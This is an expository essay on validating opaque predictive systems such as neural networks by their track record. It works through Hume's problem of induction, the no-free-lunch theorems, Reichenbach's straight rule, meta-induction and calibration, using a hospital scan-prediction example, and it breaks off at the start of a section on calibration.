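# Validating predictive systems without a causal account of how they work

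## The question and Hume's problem of induction

A predictive system is anything that takes in information and returns a prediction, such as a tide formula, a weather forecaster or a trained neural network. A neural network is a program with a very large number of numerical settings, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a predictive system can compare its predictions with what happens, or try to find out how it produces them. The first method is furthest ahead of the second for neural networks, because engineers can measure how often a network is right long before they can explain how it works.

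Suppose a hospital has a network that reads a chest scan and predicts whether the patient will need surgery within a year. The engineers who built it trained it on one set of scans and tested it on 10,000 others that they had held back, whose outcomes were known. It was right on 9,800. Neither the engineers nor anyone at the hospital can say what the network responds to in a scan. When a new patient's scan arrives, what are the doctors entitled to expect of the network's prediction, given this record? Would they be entitled to expect anything more if someone worked out how the network gets from a scan to its answer?

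The trial on the 10,000 scans is a held-out test, meaning that nobody used those cases to build the system. Predictive validation judges a system only by comparing its predictions with outcomes. People who want more than a good record want a causal explanation of the system's internals, the states and steps that lead from input to output. Such an explanation identifies which factors, if changed, would change the output, and how. It relies heavily on interventions, which are deliberate changes made from outside the system. A researcher who notices that one internal number is high whenever the network predicts surgery has only observed a pattern. If she sets that number to zero, reruns the network on the same scan and sees the prediction change, she has learned that the prediction depends on that number.

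The doctors' network is epistemically opaque to them, in the sense Humphreys (2008) defined in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person, because of her nature, could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and too complex for any group of humans to reproduce. He also pointed to an older version of the problem, the long disagreement among philosophers over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and display to know that the display represents something real. The doctors face much the same question about their network.

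It is less clear which elements of a process count as relevant, an objection Beisbart (2021) raises against Humphreys in *Opacity thought through*. If the elements are large, such as the solution of a simulation's equations for one moment, they are few enough for a scientist to know, but if they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. The same difficulty arises for a neural network. An engineer can open the file that contains its settings, and every step from scan to prediction is ordinary arithmetic, so in one sense nothing is hidden. Under Durán and Formanek's version of the definition, which Beisbart discusses, a computation is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. That does not capture the doctors' problem either, since they do not doubt the network's arithmetic.

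Beisbart's own proposal fits better, though he restricted it to simulations. He holds that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro García (2024) also treats opacity as a matter of degree in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. Alvarado (2021) observes in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that accounts that follow Humphreys usually trace opacity to a limitation of the person, such as a lack of technical skill. On any of these views, a network can be less opaque to a researcher who has studied it than to the doctor who uses it.

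A statistician can answer the doctors' first question without examining the network's internals. With 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the standard error of the error rate is about 0.14 percentage points (the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), so a 95% confidence interval for the network's true error rate runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption that Sterkenburg (2024) sets out for the mathematical theory of learning from samples in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. Under this assumption, the law of large numbers implies that the error rate of any fixed rule on a growing sample converges to its true error rate. But we cannot establish from the 10,000 scans that scan 10,001 comes from the same distribution, and it is hard to see how else we could establish this without a similar assumption.

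### Hume's argument

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume divided the objects of human reasoning into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Thought alone can establish relations of ideas, such as the theorems of geometry. It cannot establish matters of fact, because the contrary of any matter of fact is conceivable. The claim that the sun will not rise tomorrow may well be false, but it contains no contradiction. Hume held that all inferences about matters of fact beyond the reach of the senses and memory rely on cause and effect, and that people learn about causes only from experience.

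Hume's example is bread. The senses show its colour, weight and consistency, but not the qualities by which it nourishes a human body, which Hume called its "secret powers". Someone who has eaten bread and felt nourished knows that those loaves had the power at those times, and she expects another loaf that looks the same to nourish her too. Hume knew that everybody makes this inference and was willing to allow that it is a just one, but he wanted to see the reasoning that connects the proposition that past loaves of this appearance were nourishing to the separate proposition that the next one will be.

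Hume argued in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that if reason produced the inference from observed to unobserved cases, it would rely on the principle that unobserved instances resemble observed ones and that the course of nature stays the same. Commentators call this the uniformity principle. Reason would then need an argument to support the principle, and Hume recognised only two kinds of argument.

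A demonstrative argument, which reasons from ideas alone, would have to show that denying the principle is contradictory, but denying it involves no contradiction. Hume could conceive of a substance that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, yet tastes of salt or feels like fire, and of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. If we can clearly conceive of such a change in nature, no demonstration can rule it out.

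That leaves arguments from experience, which Hume called probable. Every such argument supposes that "the future will be conformable to the past", so using one to justify that supposition is circular. For example, one could argue that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, but this infers the unobserved from the observed, which is the inference in dispute.

People usually associate Hume with the conclusion that inductive inferences lack justification, but that conclusion requires an extra premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* makes explicit in a numbered reconstruction. The failure of both kinds of argument implies that no chain of reasoning leads from the observed loaves to the next one. To conclude that the inference is unjustified, one must add that an inference needs such a chain to be justified. Some scholars, including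 Don Garrett and David Owen, deny that Hume added this premise. They read him as doing psychology and concluding that something other than reason produces these inferences. Hume proposed that custom produces them, as when we come to expect flame to be hot after many hot flames. He also said that the doubt did not affect his conduct: "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point". Other philosophers drop the extra premise and look for a weaker kind of justification. Hans Reichenbach, for example, defended induction as a policy worth following without proof that it will succeed.

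For the doctors, the uniformity principle is the statistical assumption that old and new scans come from the same distribution. They cannot avoid the problem of induction by claiming only that the next prediction has a 98% chance of being right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that the demonstrative half of Hume's argument also covers this weaker claim, since we can suppose without contradiction that induction is not even likely to give correct conclusions.

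A large test does not settle the matter by itself. Hume asked what reasoning draws a conclusion from a hundred instances that it would not draw from one, when the hundred are no different from the one. Statistics partly answers him, because chance variation shrinks as the sample grows. A test on 100 scans with two errors would have left a far wider interval than the test on 10,000. But the narrower interval applies to future scans only if they come from the same distribution as the test scans. Adding more scans from last year makes the estimate for that year more exact without testing this assumption.

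Hume wrote in the *Enquiry* that the secret nature of bodies "may change, without any change in their sensible qualities". The same concern applies to systems with unknown internals. It is less serious for a network than for the bread in Hume's example in one respect, because engineers can freeze the network's settings and copy them exactly. The network that reads the new scan is then the one that passed the test, assuming the computer goes on working as it has. Two things can still go wrong without any visible change. The new scan may trigger a computation that none of the 10,000 earlier scans triggered, or surgeons may have changed their criteria for operating, so that the same features of a scan no longer go with the same outcome. An account of the internals would bear on the first possibility, although on Hume's view of causes it would itself be a generalisation from experience. It would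 do little about the second, because surgeons' criteria lie outside the network.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Machine learning is automated induction, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it, and its practical success has not solved the philosophical problem of induction. In the 1990s, Wolpert and Schaffer gave part of the problem a mathematical form in results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. A small example shows how they work. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, give four possible cases, and each case has a label, also 0 or 1. A learner has seen three of the four cases.

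| First input | Second input | Observed label | Rule A: 1 if at least one input is 1 | Rule B: 1 if exactly one input is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | unseen | 1 | 0 |

Both rules fit everything the learner has seen but give different predictions for the one remaining case. Nothing in the three observations supports preferring rule A for its apparent simplicity.

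There are sixteen possible worlds, one for each way to label the four cases. They form eight pairs, and the two worlds in a pair agree on the three seen cases but differ on the fourth. A learner that uses only the data makes the same guess in both worlds of a pair, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. Any such learner is therefore right in eight of the sixteen worlds, even if it always guesses against the apparent pattern.

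*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which traces these theorems back to Hume, counts the rules that fit a learner's observations. With n possible inputs and k possible labels, exactly k^(n−m) rules fit after the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those rules give each label. A system that reads twenty yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs. Once a learner knows the right yes-or-no answer for 10,000 of them, 2^1,038,576 rules remain, and for every other input, half of those rules give "yes" and half give "no".

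The count covers only inputs that were not in the learner's training set. Wolpert's later paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that training inputs are left out because a learner's ability to reproduce them is usually of no interest and can mislead. Counting only new inputs is right for the hospital because its next scan is almost certainly new.

The theorems seem to leave predictive validation without any justification. If a second network got only 200 of the 10,000 scans right, both networks would still be right half the time on unseen scans, averaged over all the worlds that agree with the test results. Wolpert accepted a similar conclusion about cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing among systems by their scores on data kept out of their training. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that he considered it no more justified than anti-cross-validation,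 which chooses the system with the worst score.

Critics objected to the averaging. Giving every possible world equal weight assumes that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones, which makes learning impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example that, after a thousand years of blue skies, a uniform assumption over possible colours makes green exactly as likely as blue tomorrow. Wolpert's position was that anyone who favours an algorithm must show that the real world is one of those that suit it, and that without this the algorithm has no formal justification. He never claimed that all algorithms perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, since the uniform weighting is his own assumption and he gives no adequate reason for it. Most statisticians would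 naturally side with them on the weighting, having long ago given up the uniform distribution as a neutral expression of ignorance.

A weaker theorem holds without averaging. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another such algorithm does well. In the toy example, if rule B is true, a learner that picks rule A fails and one that picks rule B succeeds. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some ways of going beyond the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald match this result to the demonstrative half of Hume's argument, that we cannot prove by mathematics alone that a given method will do well. The result does not address the other half, that arguing from experience is circular, so the theorems by themselves support rather less scepticism than Hume's full argument.

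### Justification relative to a model

Many standard learning algorithms take a second input besides the data, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model. It is a set of candidate rules, or a prior weighting of candidates, that the user supplies and that expresses her assumptions about the problem. Suppose that one user in the toy example supplies four candidates: "always 0", "copy the first input", "copy the second input" and rule A. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the data will pick rule A and predict 1 for the unseen case. If another user replaces rule A with rule B in the list, the same algorithm will predict 0. The algorithm does not determine which user's model is right, so we can fairly require only that it do as well as possible with the model it is given.

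Some algorithms provably meet that requirement. One proof covers a procedure that splits n cases into halves, trains m candidate systems on the first half, and chooses the candidate with the fewest errors on the second. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the expected error of the chosen system exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(log m / n). For twenty candidate networks and 20,000 scans, half of them held out, this bound is about 1.2 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation is instead guaranteed to converge on the worst candidate. Choosing by held-out score is therefore the better method in a clear sense, and this is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems.

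Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this answer with an objection to Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that it does not follow that they all need the same one. If he is right, the doctors have to defend particular claims rather than the uniformity of nature. A hospital can investigate these claims, for instance that the new patients resemble the tested ones and that the scanner has not changed.

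But the investigation will rest on further experience and further assumptions, so a regress replaces Hume's circle. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle, because it does not make all inductive reasoning depend on one enormous untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see the advantage but do not think it settles the matter. They accept that fully justifying a learning algorithm's conclusions would require justifying both the model and the assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution, and that trying to do this soon leads back to the original problem of induction.

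They also admit that deep neural networks are a hard case, because it is difficult to say where the method ends and the model begins. Sterkenburg adds that the standard theory seems unable to explain why such networks do well on new cases. This gap affects any guarantee, made before training, that training will yield a good network. It matters much less for the hospital's test, which began after training had produced one fixed network, because the law of large numbers holds for a fixed rule however it was made. The doctors can therefore estimate a 2% error rate without a theory of deep learning, provided they have grounds from outside the test for thinking that the next scan comes from the same source as the 10,000.

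## Reichenbach's view that knowledge is prediction

If Hume is right, the doctors cannot prove that the next scan comes from the same source as the 10,000. Reichenbach accepted this but argued that they do not need to. He held that all knowledge of the world consists of predictions that people have good reason to act on without knowing them to be true. The network's output would then differ from other medical knowledge mainly in how often it is right, and the lack of an explanation would not by itself count against it.

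### Meaning, weights and posits

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) argued that science will always only approximate the truth, because knowledge of the world involves predictions of the future and no prediction is certain. Most empiricist philosophers of the 1930s agreed that science was approximate, but he objected that they expected this defect to disappear from the finished system and based their theories of knowledge on that imaginary system.

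On Reichenbach's view of knowledge, a sentence has meaning if it is physically possible to obtain evidence that gives it a probability, as Salmon (1999) summarises the test in *Ornithology in a cubical world*. The logical positivists had required more, namely that observation could verify the sentence conclusively. In *Probability and Induction*, the last chapter of his book, Reichenbach added that a sentence has as much meaning as people can use in deciding what to do. He therefore rejected some positivists' proposal to avoid Hume's problem by reading every prediction as a report about the past. On their reading, "bread nourishes" means only that the loaves eaten so far did so, which gives nobody a reason to eat the next one.

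Claims about the past get their probability in the same way. We give a high probability to the claim that Napoleon fell ill during the battle of Leipzig, and a lower one to the claim that Caspar Hauser, a foundling who appeared in Nuremberg in 1828, was the son of a prince. Reichenbach explained the difference by the type of chronicle each claim comes from. Later checks have usually confirmed reports of the first type and have often refuted reports of the second. The probability of each claim is the frequency with which reports of its type pass such checks. This is predictive validation applied to chronicles, and it requires no account of how the chroniclers worked.

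A frequency describes a class of cases, so it is not obvious what it implies about a single case. A player who expects the next throw of a die to show something other than 1 does not know that it will. Reichenbach held that, strictly speaking, she cannot even call this probable, since the figure of 5/6 describes a long series of throws. He called her expectation a posit, a statement that a person treats as true without claiming to have proved it. She has a reason for this posit, because always betting against the 1 wins more often than any other habit. The frequency in the class is the weight of the posit. Creditors use weights in the same way when they sell a debt that may not be repaid. If debtors of a certain kind pay 70% of the time, a $1,000 debt owed by one of them is worth about $700.

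It can be sensible to act on a posit other than the one with the greatest weight. Reichenbach imagined a friend who has a one in three chance of arriving by train. The best prediction is that he will not come, but going to the station is still sensible if leaving him stranded would be more than twice as bad as a wasted trip. If the chance were one in a hundred, leaving him stranded would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

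Reichenbach regarded every statement about the future as a wager, even the statement that the sun will rise tomorrow. In *The Rise of Scientific Philosophy* (1951), a book for general readers, he called this view a functional conception of knowledge, which treats knowledge as an instrument of prediction.

### The straight rule and its vindication

The player knows the weight of her posit only because she knows the frequency for dice. Frequencies have to be learned from observation, which raises Hume's problem again. Reichenbach's rule of induction, usually called the straight rule, is to posit that the long-run frequency is close to the observed one, which is m/n after m successes in n cases, and to revise the figure as new cases come in. For the hospital's network, the rule gives 0.98. Reichenbach called this kind of posit blind because its weight is unknown, in contrast to an appraised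 posit such as the bet on the die.

To fill the gap, Reichenbach argued in his dissertation, in the manner of Kant, that people must assume a stable probability function behind their irregular data to make sense of experience at all (Benedictus and Dieks, 2013, *Reichenbach's Transcendental Probability*). By 1938 he had replaced this assumption with a decision. *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism* (Pincock, 2021) contrasts this with Bertrand Russell's view that a scientific realist must give up empiricism and accept some principles of inference that have no empirical basis.

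Reichenbach's reason for the decision was practical, and philosophers call it the pragmatic vindication of induction. He compared it to the reasoning of a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could, and so has enough reason to operate. The doctor learned by induction that nothing else could work, so the comparison only illustrates the form of the argument. Reichenbach still had to show, without using induction, that the straight rule will succeed if anything can.

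Reichenbach based the proof on the definition of a limit. In *The Theory of Probability*, published in German in 1935 and in English in 1949, he defined a probability as the limit of a relative frequency in an infinite series, and he took finding such limits to be the aim of induction. A relative frequency m/n has the limit p if, for every margin ε, however small, there is a number N such that m/n stays within ε of p for all n ≥ N. Since the straight rule always posits m/n, its posits also stay within ε of p from case N onwards. If the frequency has no limit, no method can find one.

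| Policy | The frequency has a limit | The frequency has no limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the straight rule | After finitely many cases the estimate is within any chosen margin of the limit and stays there | There is no limit to find |
| Always add 0.1 to the observed frequency | The estimate settles 0.1 away from the limit | There is no limit to find |
| Follow a clairvoyant whose record is unknown | The estimate may or may not reach the limit | There is no limit to find |
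| Make no estimate | The limit remains unknown | There is no limit to find |

No policy in the table does better than the straight rule in either column. Reichenbach compared the person who follows it to a fisherman in an unexplored part of the sea who does not know whether there are any fish there. The fisherman should cast his net, because otherwise he will certainly catch nothing.

The argument proves that if a limit exists, anyone who keeps using the straight rule will get as close to it as she likes. It does not prove that any series has a limit, that 10,000 cases are enough to come near it, or that 0.98 is more likely to be right than some other figure. It therefore supports a policy of repeated estimation but not any single estimate. Reichenbach treated causal laws as a special case of such frequencies, with a limit at or near 1, so he offered no separate justification for them.

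The table also counts only success at prediction. The fisherman loses little by casting his net, but doctors who act on a wrong prediction may operate on someone who did not need it. If the doctors can fall back on their own judgement, "make no estimate" is a real alternative, and the table does not show that using the network is better for their patients.

### Rival rules and late convergence

Infinitely many rules converge to the same limit as the straight rule, one for every correction that shrinks to zero as the number of cases, n, grows. When a system has been right in 80 of 100 cases, the straight rule gives 0.80, while the rule "add 15/n to the observed frequency" gives 0.95. If the system continues to be right 80% of the time, the second rule gives 0.815 after 1,000 cases and 0.8015 after 10,000, approaching the same limit of 0.80.

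Reichenbach saw this himself. In *Probability and Induction* he replied that a correction could speed up convergence or delay it, that we do not know which, and that making no correction carries the smallest risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* describes this reply as vague. In *The Theory of Probability* he treated the rival rules as equivalent descriptions and the choice between them as unimportant. The entry objects that they are equivalent only in the limit. Both criticisms are right. If the true limit is 0.95, the rival rule is exactly right after 100 cases and the straight rule is off by 0.15, and nothing in the definition of a limit makes this less likely than the reverse.

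Wesley Salmon, a former student of Reichenbach, later tried to exclude the rivals by adding conditions. One was that the estimates for all possible outcomes must add up to 1. "Add 15/n" violates this if we also apply it to failures, since it then gives 0.95 for success and 0.35 for failure. Another was that an estimate must not change when someone only describes the outcomes differently. These conditions exclude many rules, but they still allow some that converge to the same limit as the straight rule, such as using only the first half of the cases or only the most recent half. If the system got 45 of its first 50 cases right and 35 of the next 50, the first of these rules gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.70.

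If the system is getting worse, the choice between these figures matters a great deal, and the vindication does not help us make it. It also gives no date by which any of the rules must be close to the limit. For example, surgeons might change their criteria the day after the hospital's test, so that the network is right only half the time from then on. A user who applies the straight rule to the whole record would need another 470,000 scans to come within one percentage point of the new long-run frequency, which would take almost thirteen years at 100 scans a day.

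Reichenbach conceded that a limit reached too late for us to observe is as useless to us as no limit. He therefore restated the argument in terms of a practical limit, where the frequency settles within a series of cases short enough for people to observe. The table keeps its form, but the straight rule then succeeds only if there is a practical limit, and we do not know that one exists.

His better answer was that scientists rarely use the straight rule on one series alone. Chemists had found that almost every substance melts when heated enough, but they had not managed to melt carbon. Applied to the record for carbon alone, the rule predicts that carbon never melts. The record for other substances suggests that the chemists had not yet made it hot enough. Reichenbach called such combinations concatenated inductions and held that a network of them finds limits sooner than a single induction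 does. A hospital reasons in this way when it discards old results because past changes in surgical practice have made them misleading. But he admitted that the posits at the highest level are always blind, which makes the whole system of knowledge a blind posit.

The vindication therefore lets Reichenbach recommend 0.98 to the doctors as a posit, but without the margin of error a statistician would give. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he would be arguing in a circle if he assumed that the cases were independent and came from one distribution.

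### The single case and the reference class

A patient wants to know about her own scan, but a frequency describes many scans. A probability is therefore defined only relative to a reference class, the set of cases from which the frequency comes. Reichenbach made this explicit in his notation by writing P(A, B) = p for "the probability from A to B", where A is the reference class. In the hospital example, A is the set of scans that the network reads and B is the set of correct predictions.

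Reichenbach put the patient's complaint strongly by asking why statistics about other people should interest us when a doctor says that a friend will probably die, since our friend may be one of the few who recover. He replied that believing the doctor in all such cases will spare us many disappointments. Even a one-off decision belongs to the series of all the decisions in a person's life, and someone who always posits the more probable event will be right more often over that series.

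This reply needs a second rule, because the straight rule takes us only from an observed frequency to a long-run frequency, and we still have to get from there to a prediction about one case. *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, a critical study of Reichenbach's argument, contends that he has to justify the two rules together and that no reasonable practical standpoint could justify the straight rule alone. It also finds that an agent can justifiably use the second rule only under strict conditions. For instance, she must know the probability and know that she will deal with almost all the members of the series. A hospital that uses one network for years might come close to meeting the second of these conditions, but a patient with a single scan does not.

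Choosing the reference class is harder. Reichenbach's example is a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, who belongs to the class of forty-year-olds, the class of people with tuberculosis and many other classes, each with its own death rate. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which here is forty-year-old men with tuberculosis. A careful doctor will narrow the class further by taking an X-ray. We can ignore a feature, such as the first letter of the man's name, only if it makes no difference to the death rate.

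He supported the advice with a calculation. If an event occurs in half of all cases, someone who always predicts it is right 50% of the time. If the cases are split into two equal groups, and the event occurs in 1/4 of the first and 3/4 of the second, someone who predicts it only in the second group is right 75% of the time.

The same division can reveal weaknesses in the hospital's network. If 400 of the 10,000 test patients had a metal implant and the network was wrong about 40 of them, its error rate is 10% for patients with implants and about 1.7% for everyone else. A new patient with an implant should go by the 10%. But if she is also over ninety, and only three test patients were both, the narrowest class is nearly useless, because the error rate could still be more than 60% even if the network was right about all three. She must then use a wider class, either patients with implants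 or patients over ninety. These may have different error rates, and Reichenbach's advice gives her no way to choose between them.

It also gives her no way to choose which features to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection with an example from science: to estimate how likely general relativity was to be true before anyone tested it, we would have to decide whether to count astrological theories in the reference class. With an opaque network the difficulty is practical, because the network's errors may depend on a feature of the scans that nobody at the hospital has thought to record.

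### Grue

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, published in 1955, two years after Reichenbach died, contains an objection that no amount of data can remove. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, since t is still in the future. The straight rule therefore gives a frequency of 1 for both properties. For an emerald that is not examined before t, it recommends two incompatible posits, that the emerald will be green and that it will be blue.

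The vindication still holds for "green" and "grue" separately. If emeralds stay green after t, the observed frequency of grue emeralds will then fall toward zero, as the proof requires. Until t, however, the proof gives no reason to prefer green to grue. Similarly, a network's test results from before December fit both "right 98% of the time" and "right 98% of the time until December, then wrong".

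Goodman's solution was to make predictions with words that people have often used in successful predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". He called such words entrenched. His solution describes fairly well how people make predictions, but as a justification it relies on past success, so it cannot replace the assumption Hume questioned.

### The clairvoyant and meta-induction

Another objection is that events can be predictable even when their frequency has no limit, contrary to the right-hand column of the table. For example, a series could begin with 1 success, 2 failures, 4 successes and 8 failures, with each run twice as long as the one before. The frequency of successes would keep swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the straight rule's estimate would never settle. But a clairvoyant who foresaw each event would be right every time, as would anyone who noticed the doubling.

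In *Probability and Induction* Reichenbach replied that the clairvoyant's record is also a series. A person who applies the straight rule to it will learn to trust her if she is always right, because the frequency of her correct predictions then has the limit 1, and will find out if she is an impostor. We can therefore have inductive grounds for replacing induction with a better method, and Reichenbach thought that this often happens in science.

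This shows that someone who uses induction can come to recognise a good clairvoyant, but not that he will predict as well as she does, particularly if many supposed clairvoyants take turns at being right. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, has worked on this problem since the 2000s, most fully in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). He claims that the best policy is to weight all available methods by their past success, which he calls meta-induction, and he supports this with a theorem from machine learning. He does not claim that induction about events is itself the best possible method.

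In the theorem, k methods each issue a number between 0 and 1 in every round, such as a probability that the patient will need surgery. Once the outcome is known, each method incurs a loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance between its number and the outcome. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the k numbers. A method whose losses so far add up to L gets the weight e^(−ηL), where η is a small positive number, so its weight shrinks as its losses grow.

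The proof uses the sum of the weights, which starts at k. In a round where the meta-inductivist's own loss is ℓ, the sum falls to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. After n rounds it is at least as large as the weight of the best single method. Therefore the meta-inductivist's total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most (ln k)/η + ηn/8. If η is √(8 ln k / n), this bound equals √(n ln k / 2). The average excess loss per round, called the regret, is then at most √(ln k / 2n).

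The bound is about 0.011 for 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, and rises only to about 0.026 for a million methods over the same number of rounds. With 10 methods and 100 rounds, it is about 0.107, which is too large to be of much use. The theorem requires no assumptions about where the outcomes come from, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them to cause as many errors as possible.

Meta-induction does not guarantee good predictions. If all ten methods are no better than guessing, so is their average, and the bound does not cover methods outside the pool. The bound limits the average loss over all n rounds, so it alone would allow a run of about a hundred very bad predictions among the 10,000. It also requires the outcome after every round, but the hospital has to wait a year for each outcome. The theorem also does not apply to the simpler policy of following whichever method has the best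 record so far. Two methods can alternate so that whichever is leading always gets the next prediction wrong. Someone who follows the leader is then never right, even though each method is right half the time.

Schurz then argues that meta-induction currently favours scientific induction because it has had the best record so far. The argument is not circular, because the theorem does not presuppose induction. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2020), thinks this comes remarkably close to an actual justification, but that it justifies staying with induction only for now. That is enough for a hospital, provided it keeps tracking outcomes and comparing the network with its alternatives after the first test.

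### From hypotheses to predictive methods

*A pragmatic justification for predictive methods* (Huegerich, 2025) stays closer to Reichenbach's original argument but applies the vindication to predictive methods instead of hypotheses. Huegerich defines a predictive method as a complete procedure for getting from an input to a prediction, including any tacit knowledge needed to carry it out. The paper is a preprint that Huegerich calls preliminary and incomplete, and its section on Schurz is still empty.

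Finding a method that could have predicted the data is much harder than finding a hypothesis that fits them afterwards. Suppose ten points lie exactly on a line. Drawing the best-fitting line through any eight or nine of them correctly predicts each remaining point, so this method passes all 100 possible tests. A wild curve through the same ten points also passes these tests, but nobody could have chosen it without first seeing all ten.

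Huegerich's vindication then follows Reichenbach's. If there is a reliable method for a given class of predictions, it must have succeeded so far, so the only known method with a perfect record is also the only known candidate. If there is no reliable method, we lose no chance of reliable prediction by using the one with the perfect record. Rules like "add 15/n" are less of a problem here, because we compare methods by the predictions they have made or could have made so far, rather than by where they end up in the limit.

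The argument is weaker for a system like the hospital's network, which makes errors. Huegerich concedes that, among such systems, a reliable one may not have the best record, because luck affects the scores. The argument also assumes a class of similar predictions over which to count successes, which raises the reference class problem again. When the class is in doubt, Huegerich proposes widening it to all the predictions a person makes, weighted by importance, but the draft leaves open what justifies treating past and future members of the class alike.

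Huegerich's most original suggestion concerns Goodman's "grue" problem. In the draft's example, a student weighs a dumbbell repeatedly during the day and always gets 3 pounds. A rival method predicts that it weighs "thrine" pounds, which means 3 until eleven at night and 9 afterwards. This method requires checking the clock, but before eleven the check has never changed a prediction. Huegerich therefore credits the successful predictions only to the simpler method of always predicting 3. This works better for procedures than for words, because we can establish whether a procedure uses a clock, whereas Goodman could reply that "green" looks just as odd to someone who grew up with "grue". The argument shows only that the record doesn't support the prediction of 9, not that the dumbbell will weigh 3 pounds at midnight.

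The same rule applies to a neural network. Suppose some step in the hospital's network affects the prediction only when a scan shows a pacemaker, and none of the 10,000 test scans showed one. Under Huegerich's rule, the 98% record belongs to the network without that step, so the first patient with a pacemaker will get a prediction from an untested method. But the rule excludes a step only if someone can identify it as having had no effect. An engineer could find such a step in an ordinary program by reading the code, but in a trained network she would have to study the internals.

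## Validation by conditional expectation

Statisticians' case for judging a system's predictions without studying its internals starts from the ideal prediction, the conditional expectation. This is Reichenbach's frequency for a very narrow reference class, the cases that share all the information the system receives.

Suppose from now on that the hospital's network gives each patient a probability of surgery instead of a yes or no. Let X be the scan, and let Y be 1 if the patient needs surgery within a year and 0 if not. The conditional expectation E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among patients whose scan is x, which is the share of them who need surgery within a year.

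No other prediction based on the scan has a smaller expected squared error. Take the patients who share a scan x, and write m for E[Y | X = x]. If a system predicts p for them, its error on one patient is Y − p, which equals (Y − m) + (m − p). Squaring this and averaging over the patients gives

E[(Y − p)² | X = x] = E[(Y − m)² | X = x] + (m − p)².

The cross term 2(Y − m)(m − p) averages to zero because m − p is the same for all these patients and Y − m averages to zero. Only the last term depends on p, so the expected squared error is smallest when p = m. If 30% of the patients need surgery, for example, the expected squared error is 0.21 + (0.3 − p)², which is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.3 and 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5.

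*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the conditional expectation is also the best guide to action under other ways of counting costs. Suppose reserving an operating slot for a patient who turns out not to need it costs $1,000, and finding a slot at short notice costs $4,000. The hospital should then reserve a slot whenever the probability of surgery is above 0.2. If finding a slot at short notice costs only $1,500, the threshold rises to 0.4. A patient with a probability of 0.3 would get a reserved slot in the first case but not in the second, and the hospital can use the same prediction in both.

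This validation does not depend on how the system arrives at its prediction. It does not depend on causes either, since E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among patients whose scans happened to be x, not the outcome that would follow if someone changed x.

Nobody can check the conditional expectation for a single scan. If the network received only a patient's age and sex, thousands of patients would share each value of X, and the hospital could count how many needed surgery. But a scan contains so much detail that no two are the same. If the network predicts 0.3 for a patient and she needs surgery, her outcome is compatible with a true probability of 0.3, 0.9 or 1, and would refute only a prediction of exactly 0.

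Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, add that we cannot tell from observed outcomes whether true probabilities between 0 and 1 exist. Half the patients might already be certain to have surgery and the rest certain not to, while no feasible computation on the scans could tell the two groups apart. A prediction of 0.5 for everyone would then fit everything we could observe, although it would be wrong about every patient.

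Financial forecasters have the same problem. A bank's model gives a probability distribution for next week's return on a portfolio, and a week later the bank observes one return. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, points out that this return can refute the distribution only if the model rules it out, and in practice the model allows every return. He concludes that we should ask whether the model has done what we built it to do, rather than whether it is correct.

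### Calibration and resolution

We can check the average outcome over many cases that received the same prediction. A system f is calibrated if, for every value p that it predicts, E[Y | f(X) = p] = p. If the network is calibrated, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives 0.3 should need surgery, even if no two of them have the same scan.

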